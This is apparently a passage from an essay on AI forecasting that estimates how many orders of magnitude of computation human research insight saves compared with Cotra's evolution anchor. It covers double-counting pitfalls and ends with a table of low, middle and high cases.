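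Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 researchers each spend 2,000 hours a year on the problem for ten years. If a human brain performs 10^15 FLOP per second, their thinking comes to 7×10^27 FLOP, or about 10^28. That is about 20 times the computation of the largest known training run as of mid-2026, and 13 orders of magnitude less than evolution used.

The result doesn't depend much on the details. With ten times as many researchers, the difference is still 12 orders of magnitude. We should also count the computation used in their experiments, but experiments equal to 20 of the largest training runs would only double the total.

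The computation behind human insight can be no greater than that of all human thought. Epoch AI estimates that about 100 billion people have ever lived. At 10^24 FLOP each by the age of 32, their brains performed about 10^35 FLOP in total. Cotra's figure for evolution is a million times larger, so human insight would save about six orders of magnitude even if the computation needed to build AI included all the thinking that produced language, mathematics and computers.

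Researchers need so much less search because they can reject many designs by argument, without building and testing them. When a design does fail, they can often work out why and tell others. They also do most of their testing on a small scale. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* notes that developers use small models to adjust the training process, then put most of their computing budget into one large run, rather than dividing it among millions of tiny models with slightly different designs.

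These figures don't account for the scarcity of researchers. A company can buy another 10^26 FLOP of computing, but it can't buy an equal amount of thought from people who understand the problem if there are too few of them. Measuring research in FLOP therefore shows how efficient it is as a search, but not how soon it will succeed.

*Why is neuron count of human brain relevant to AI timelines?* raises an objection that applies to this whole calculation. Evolution used far more computation to produce human brains than any one brain performs. The researchers could think efficiently only because evolution had already used 10^41 FLOP to produce their brains. If that computation is counted as part of the human route, the total is slightly more than evolution used, and human insight has saved no computation.

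Whether to include evolution's computation in the total needed to produce AI depends on the question. A history of how intelligence came to exist on Earth would include it. A developer deciding what to do next can leave it out, because human brains exist whichever method the developer chooses. Similarly, someone who looks up a logarithm in a table doesn't have to repeat the work of the people who compiled it. Forecasts of AI should also leave out evolution's computation, because they estimate how much more computation developers need.

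The objection does refute the stronger claim that intelligence must be easy to find from nothing because human research takes few resources. The researchers did not start from nothing. Shulman and Bostrom similarly argue that evolution's success does not by itself show that engineers will succeed quickly. Evidence that they will has to come from what engineers have done.

### Counting the same saving twice

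Forecasters can easily count the value of human-written text twice. A forecaster might attribute the whole difference of 14 orders of magnitude between Grok 4's training and the evolution anchor to better designs, then add a further saving for the knowledge in the text. The difference already includes that saving, because the knowledge helped make the training run so short.

The computation that went into the text is hard to estimate. Llama 2 trained on two trillion words or pieces of words. If each took a writer three seconds, the writing took about 6×10^27 FLOP in human brains, close to the figure for 100,000 researchers. But people spent much longer discovering what they wrote about, so the total is larger, though no more than the 10^35 FLOP for all human thought.

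AlphaGo Zero used no human games, so its saving came from its design and from having a perfect simulator. No comparable result for language models separates the saving from design from the saving from human-written training text. Until one does, it is safer to estimate a single saving for all human insight, including the insight in that text.

The other mistake to avoid is counting evolution's waste twice. The 17 orders of magnitude between the evolution and lifetime anchors already include the waste that Shulman and Bostrom describe. Someone who subtracts ten orders for waste and then another 17 for copying the brain is left with 10^14 FLOP, a tenth of a second of one brain's activity. To estimate the value of insight, one has to subtract from the 17 orders those that any competent engineer would save.

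### Low, middle and high estimates

These corrections let us estimate the saving simply. We take evolution's 10^41 FLOP and remove the waste that an engineer could avoid without understanding intelligence, which leaves the compute a well-run search would need without insight. We then compare that with the human route, which needs about 10^28 FLOP, including the research. The allowance for waste is a judgement, and it accounts for most of the difference between the cases.

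| Case | Avoidable waste | Cost of a well-run search without insight | Saving from insight | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 orders | 10^31 FLOP | 3 orders | Simple designs work, so a well-run search finds one fairly soon |
| Middle | 5 orders | 10^36 FLOP | 8 orders | Good learning algorithms are rare, but evolution searched for them inefficiently |
| High | None | 10^41 FLOP | 13 orders | An artificial search would need as much computation as evolution used |

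The high case is hard to believe because it requires that natural selection wasted nothing an engineer could easily avoid. The low and middle cases are both reasonable. Cotra's genome anchor falls between them, since a search that takes 10^33 FLOP would leave five orders of magnitude for insight to save. However, that search already relies on gradients, which are a human idea.

The saving could also be smaller than in the low case. If avoiding waste saved 13 orders of magnitude or more, which is within the range of Shulman and Bostrom's guesses, a well-run search would need no more compute than the human route. The saving could be larger if a developer could copy a finished design of the brain without doing any research. They would then need only the lifetime anchor's 10^24 FLOP, which adds four orders of magnitude to the saving in each case and brings the high case up to the ceiling of 17.
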